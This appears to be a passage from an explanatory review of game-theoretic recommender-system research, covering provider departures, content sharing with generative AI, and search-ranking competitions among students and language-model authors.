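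In their model, one user arrives in each round and the system shows her one provider's content. Rounds are grouped into phases, such as months. A provider leaves for good if it gets fewer displays in a phase than its own minimum. The system knows these minimums, but it must learn how often each type of user arrives and how much each type likes each provider.

Suppose there are two equally common types of user, one that likes only the first of two providers and one that likes only the second. A phase has 100 rounds, and to stay, the first provider needs 10 displays per phase and the second needs 60. If the system always shows the best match, the second provider gets about 50 displays and soon leaves, after which half the users get nothing they like. The system can prevent this by also showing the second provider to about a fifth of the users who prefer the first. Those users get nothing from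 it, but average satisfaction is about 0.9 per round instead of 0.5.

The same subsidy would be a mistake if only 10 per cent of users liked the second provider. Keeping that provider would take about 50 wasted displays per phase, and average satisfaction would be about 0.5, compared with 0.9 if the provider were allowed to leave. Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that never subsidising any provider and always keeping every provider each do badly in some cases.

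Their algorithm begins with a learning period in which it gives every provider at least its minimum, so that none leaves before it has estimated users' tastes and chosen which providers to keep. It then plans each phase to benefit users as much as possible while meeting the minimums of the chosen providers.

They measure its performance by regret, which is the total satisfaction lost compared with the best algorithm that knows users' tastes and arrival rates from the start. If phases are not too long, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). For a million rounds that is about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, except by logarithmic factors.

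The guarantee holds only if each phase has more than enough displays to meet every provider's minimum during the learning period. Choosing the best set of providers can also take time exponential in their number, though a faster version does nearly as well as a benchmark set at about 63 per cent of the optimum.

The most doubtful assumption is that the system knows the minimum each provider needs to stay. Ben-Porat and Torkan show that without this knowledge regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round need not shrink however long the system runs. A real platform could ask providers what they need, but they would have a reason to exaggerate. The providers in this model are also less strategic than those in the 2018 model, because they can stay or leave but can't change what they make.

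Ben-Porat and colleagues' work on "departing bandits" (2022) deals with users who may leave for good after a bad recommendation. In *Fiduciary Bandits* (2020), written with Tennenholtz and others, the system may not recommend an option that it expects to be worse for a user than her own choice. Neither includes strategic providers. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) describes a similar gap in other studies, which let either users or providers come and go but keep the other group fixed.

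### Generative AI as a competitor

Ben-Porat's more recent papers are about platforms that can produce content themselves. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) ask when providers would let a platform's AI use their work. Each provider chooses the quality of its content and how much of that content to share with the AI. Higher quality costs more to produce. The quality of the AI's output is proportional to the total quality shared. Users divide their attention between the providers and the AI in proportion to quality, and the platform pays a fraction of the AI's revenue to the providers who shared.

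When qualities are fixed, a provider does best by sharing either everything or nothing. It should share everything if the fraction returned exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the provider's own quality divided by the sum of all providers' quality and the AI quality that comes from other providers' content. Large providers have higher thresholds because their content would strengthen the AI most.

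For example, suppose three providers have qualities 6, 3 and 1. The AI gains half a unit of quality from each unit shared, and the platform returns 55 per cent of the AI's revenue. If nobody shares, the thresholds are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, so the two smaller providers gain by sharing. Once they do, the AI has a quality of 2 and the largest provider's threshold falls to 6/12, or 50 per cent, so that provider shares too. The table shows how the revenue is divided.

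| | Nobody shares | Everybody shares |
|---|---|---|
| Provider with quality 6 | 60% | 51% |
| Provider with quality 3 | 30% | 25.5% |
| Provider with quality 1 | 10% | 8.5% |
| Platform | 0% | 15% |

Every provider ends up with less, but each would lose more by withholding its content while the others share. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma.

Keinan and Ben-Porat study providers who choose the quality of their content as well as whether to share it with the AI. They prove that if the platform returns all of the AI's revenue to providers, the only equilibrium is one where every provider shares. For a common family of cost functions, a small fraction of the revenue is enough when there are many providers. But a smaller fraction weakens the incentive to make good content. Keinan and Ben-Porat give an efficient algorithm for finding a fraction that brings the platform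 close to its maximum revenue while leaving providers almost no reason to withhold content. In their simulations, when the AI was stronger, a smaller fraction was enough to get everyone to share, but the fraction that maximised the platform's revenue was larger.

Like the 2018 model, this one has strategic providers and pure equilibria. It leaves out differences between users' tastes, and the platform influences providers by paying them instead of choosing whose item to display. Total traffic can grow with the quality of human content, so users respond to what providers make, but only in aggregate. The platform's goal is revenue, so the fraction that is optimal for the platform may not be the best one for users or providers.

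AI tools can also make providers depend on each other's work. Ohayon and colleagues designed their scheme of fixed maximum shares for providers whose AI writing tools draw on other providers' content. One provider's effort then improves everyone's quality and, they assume, makes the others' effort more productive. They show that two standard contests, one giving all the attention to the best work and the other dividing it in proportion to quality, can lack a pure equilibrium in this setting.

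Under their scheme, providers may need help to reach the best equilibrium. For example, suppose two providers each have a maximum share of 0.5, and full effort costs each of them 0.3. A provider who works alone achieves a quality of 0.4 and earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which doesn't cover the cost. If both work, each achieves 0.8 and earns 0.4. Both working is an equilibrium, but so is neither working, because neither provider gains by starting alone. Ohayon and colleagues choose the shares assuming that providers reach the better equilibrium. For large random networks of providers, they prove that a simple method comes close to the best total quality. The method supports as many of the lowest-cost providers as the available attention allows.

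This model keeps the 2018 requirement that every game have a pure equilibrium, and the platform can still withhold attention from providers. But a provider now chooses how hard to work instead of which item to offer, and the quality of its content depends on what others do.

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025), by Taitler, Madmon, Tennenholtz and Ben-Porat, models just one content firm and one AI company competing for users. The firm decides how much of its data to share, and the AI company then decides how much more to buy from outside experts. The main result is that the firm may be willing to pay the AI company to take its data. Like the providers in the 2018 paper, the firm acts strategically, but it does not compete with other providers for a mediator's displays, and the AI company pursues its own profit.

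## Evidence from experiments, simulations and working platforms

The theorems assume that providers notice what a system rewards and change their content accordingly. Researchers at the Technion have tested this with competitions in which students write short documents for a search engine to rank. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues ran the first one, with 52 students, 31 queries and eight rounds, and reported it in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017).

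Most of the queries were about products or services, such as "used car parts". Five students competed on each query (six on one), and each student competed on three queries. They wrote plain text of up to 150 words. From the second round, they saw how the previous round's documents had ranked, but the organisers never told them how the ranking worked. They could copy parts of a rival's text, but a complete copy was placed at the bottom of the ranking.

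At first, the winner on each query earned 2/3 of a point of extra exam credit and every other student earned 1/3. Many students who weren't winning hardly changed their documents, a kind of inertia that better-response dynamics do not account for. From the fifth round, the organisers therefore gave the top three students 1, 2/3 and 1/3 of a point and the rest nothing.

### Why students copied the winners

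Raifer and colleagues looked at documents that lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. They measured features such as the share of the query's words that a document contained and how varied its vocabulary was. Before these documents won, their values moved towards those of the winners, whether they had started higher or lower. For rounds with a new winner, a statistical model used such changes to predict which documents would win, without any information about the ranking method. It classified 87.8 per cent of documents correctly, against 75.3 per cent for predicting that every one would lose again.

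Copying the winners makes sense for an author who doesn't know how the ranker scores documents. Suppose documents differ only in how often they use the query's words, and the score rises up to some ideal number of uses and then falls. If a document with two uses loses to one with six, the ideal must be more than two. The losing author should add some uses, but no more than needed for a chance of winning, because each change takes effort and moves the text away from what the author wanted to publish. Raifer and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that copying the winners is an equilibrium.

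The students responded to the ranking by imitation, whereas providers in the 2018 model can work out what each item would earn. The competition also fixed the query, so students could not leave a crowded topic for another, which is the choice that matters in the convergence theorems. The competition was small, tested only changes to text, and concerned search, where users state what they want.

The share of relevant documents fell over the rounds, but competition may not be the only cause. From the second round, the ranking method also rewarded students for making their documents less like a sample they had all received, and some did so by adding irrelevant material.

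### Changing the ranking to change the documents

*Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Goren and colleagues (2021) planted documents at the top of the ranking. Some were irrelevant to the query, and others covered only one aspect of it. Students still imitated them, and their own documents developed the same faults. Because the experimenters chose which documents appeared at the top, this is better evidence that rankings cause the copying.

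Mordo, Reinman and colleagues then tested whether a different ranking rule would reduce it. Forty students competed on 15 queries over seven rounds. Each query had two separate contests, with four students in each. One contest ranked documents by relevance alone, while the other gave equal weight to relevance and to being different from the documents ranked above. The students didn't know there were two rules. In the table, a similarity of 1 means that two documents use the same words in the same proportions.

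| | Relevance only | Relevance and diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of documents in the same ranking | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Similarity of successive winners by different authors | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Winners that fell to second place in the next round | 26% | 11% |
| Winners that fell to third place in the next round | 3% | 23% |

Under the diversity rule, a winning document that lost first place to a close copy usually fell to third, because it now resembled the document above it. Ranking quality, judged by relevance, did not differ significantly between the two rules. About 13 per cent of the documents were the unchanged starting text, mostly from students who had lost interest. The researchers excluded these from the copying analysis, so the similarity figures describe only active competitors.

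This experiment comes closest to testing Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's main claim, that a designer can change what providers make by changing what the system shows. It provides less evidence about stability. Mordo, Reinman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when authors don't know the rule and try to limit their regret, but Reinman and colleagues later show that a similar rule may have no equilibrium when authors know it.

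A recommended item usually has to appeal to many users at once, which is more like writing one document for several queries. *Competitive Retrieval* found that authors had more trouble improving their rankings in that case, and proved that an equilibrium need not exist.

### Language models as authors

Organisers have to rerun a student competition for every new ranking method, so Kurland and Tennenholtz suggested using automated authors. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, did this with small language models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Each author received the query, its current document and some past rankings, and revised its text over 30 rounds.

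They compared contests between four Llama authors with the students' relevance-only contests. In both, the documents became more like the winners' over time, but the models' documents were more alike. The difference in outright copying was small. After seven rounds, the students' contests had an average of 3.8 distinct documents out of four, and the models' had 3.6 or 3.75, depending on the prompt. Copying was much more common in contests between five Gemma authors, where only about half the documents were distinct by the end.

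Human raters scored the models' winning documents higher for quality than the students' (2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, compared with 2.05 to 2.15), but slightly lower for relevance. Telling the models not to copy made their documents more distinct, but the winning ones were less relevant and of lower quality in most rounds.

All the authors in a contest were copies of one model with different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the shared model, and a contest between different models could produce more variety.

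Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues also found that the choice of language model affected the contests more than the choice of ranking method. All the methods they compared ranked documents by relevance alone and differed only in how they estimated it, so this finding doesn't show that a designer can't steer providers. The students' documents did change when the ranking also rewarded something besides relevance.

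*RLRF* (2025) describes training models to write documents using the results of simulated contests, and reports that even untrained models with good prompts consistently beat students at improving a document in a single round. Such tools partly answer the NeurIPS reviewers who doubted that providers know enough to find profitable changes. They could also make competition less fair because, as Kurland and Tennenholtz warned, publishers without them would lose out in the rankings.

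### Simulating a platform that loses providers

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, including Ben-Porat, 2020) is the main simulation study and concerns providers who leave. It uses much the same rule for departures as the later model of Ben-Porat and Torkan, but supplies the system with users' tastes from the start.

For each type of request q, the system chooses the share π(q, c) to send to each provider c. If Q(q) is the expected number of such requests and r(q, c) is a user's satisfaction with the match, the system maximises the sum of

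Q(q) × π(q, c) × r(q, c)

over all requests and providers. The shares for each type of request must add up to 1, and any provider that receives requests must receive at least the minimum it needs to stay. As in Ben-Porat and Torkan's model, the hard part is deciding which providers to keep. Mladenov and colleagues first solve an easier version in which the system can partly keep a provider, and then round the answer.

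One of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's examples has six users and three providers, and each provider needs two users per period to stay. If the system sends every user to their best match, the third provider gets only one user and leaves. With one choice of numbers, total satisfaction then falls from 10.1 to 8.1 per period. The system could instead move one of the second provider's users to the third provider, and one of the first provider's users to the second. The two users who move lose 0.1 each, but all three providers stay and the total is 9.9.

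The larger simulations used artificial tastes, film ratings from MovieLens and a 2010 record of who followed whom on Twitter. One test with artificial tastes had 50 providers and about 900 users, and each user saw four providers per period. The table gives the results for two assumptions about how much users value the later recommendations.

| | User welfare: best match | User welfare: planned matching | Providers left: best match | Providers left: planned matching |
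|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four count equally | 48.6 | 63.6 | 12 | 34 |
| Each counts a tenth as much as the one before | 13.5 | 18.0 | 12 | 47 |

Planned matching raised user welfare by 31 to 34 per cent, though some of the users best served by the best-match rule were worse off. It also kept more providers, by a margin that depends on how tastes are spread. In a separate test with one recommendation per period, planned matching kept 48 of 50 providers when audiences were evenly spread, compared with about 44 under the best-match rule. When some topics were much more popular than others, planned matching kept 42, compared with 34.

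Mladenov and colleagues report that, with the MovieLens and Twitter data, planned matching also kept more providers and raised average satisfaction. These data make the tastes more realistic but not the departures, because the researchers treated each film as a provider and chose the minimum below which it would "leave".

They also tried choosing providers at random, with better matches more likely to be chosen. This did worse than always showing the best match, because it spread attention across providers without ensuring that any particular one got enough to stay. Random selection can improve what providers offer in the 2018 model, but it can't here because providers can only stay or leave.

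### Stability can conflict with user welfare

In *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) simulate providers who change their content. An AI search system writes an answer from the providers' documents and cites some of them. Each provider wants citations but is penalized for moving away from its original document. The system can give all the credit to the document closest to the answer, or split it among the documents using a softmax or linear rule.

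The linear rule gives better documents only a small advantage. Suppose one of five providers has a document at a distance of 0.1 from the answer and the other four have documents at 0.3. The closest document gets all the credit under winner-takes-all, but only 24 per cent under the steepest linear rule, compared with 20 per cent under an equal split.

Dekel and colleagues prove that providers always settle under the linear rule if the answer draws on every document, but may not if it draws only on the documents closest to the question, as it does in most AI search systems. In 500 simulated contests for each setting, providers rarely settled under winner-takes-all. They always settled under softmax when the answer used every document, although a steep enough softmax can keep them switching endlessly in some games.

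Users generally did better under winner-takes-all, with more relevant answers and citations. But answers were less relevant than under the gentler rules when the system wrote them entirely from all the providers' documents and added no knowledge of its own. Providers did worse under winner-takes-all because they had to change their documents more. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz require stability, and these simulations suggest that this requirement can make users worse off even when the system never leaves a slot empty.

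These results also differ from the 2019 theorem that providers reach a stable state under ranking by relevance. In that setting, rivals on other topics don't affect a provider, whereas any document the AI search system uses can shift the answer that all the providers are trying to match. The competitions are inconclusive about whether providers reach a stable state. In 2017, most students could hold first place for no more than three rounds in a row, while the language models made smaller and smaller changes over 30 rounds.

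### From simulations to working platforms

On the Web, it is hard to separate publishers' responses to a ranking from other changes to their pages. Search engines also keep changing their coverage and ranking methods, as Raifer and colleagues point out. Classrooms and simulations avoid these problems. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues wrote in 2025 that observational studies of changing web pages existed, but that how publishers respond to ranking incentives was still an open question. A field experiment could give some creators a different exposure rule, but they would still compete with creators in the comparison group, so the change could affect both groups.

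The 2020 study had several coauthors at Google Research, and Ben-Porat did part of the work as an intern there, but the paper reports only simulations. None of the competitions or simulations described here used the Shapley mediator, so they can't show how it would perform on a platform.

The 2020 study by Mladenov and colleagues also has a different aim from Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's paper. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz start from conditions on fairness to providers, whereas Mladenov and colleagues support a provider only if doing so raises total user welfare. Mladenov and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with a richer account of strategic behaviour, but note that its model doesn't follow a platform over time. They leave for future work the case of providers who change topic or cut quality.

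Martin Mladenov and Craig Boutilier returned to the subject with Guy Tennenholtz (not Moshe) in *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024), which treats recommendation as mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a good overall result. Hron and colleagues (2023) study similar incentives through "exposure games", in which creators compete for users' attention. Dekel and colleagues cite both papers alongside the 2018 paper as work on strategic content creators.
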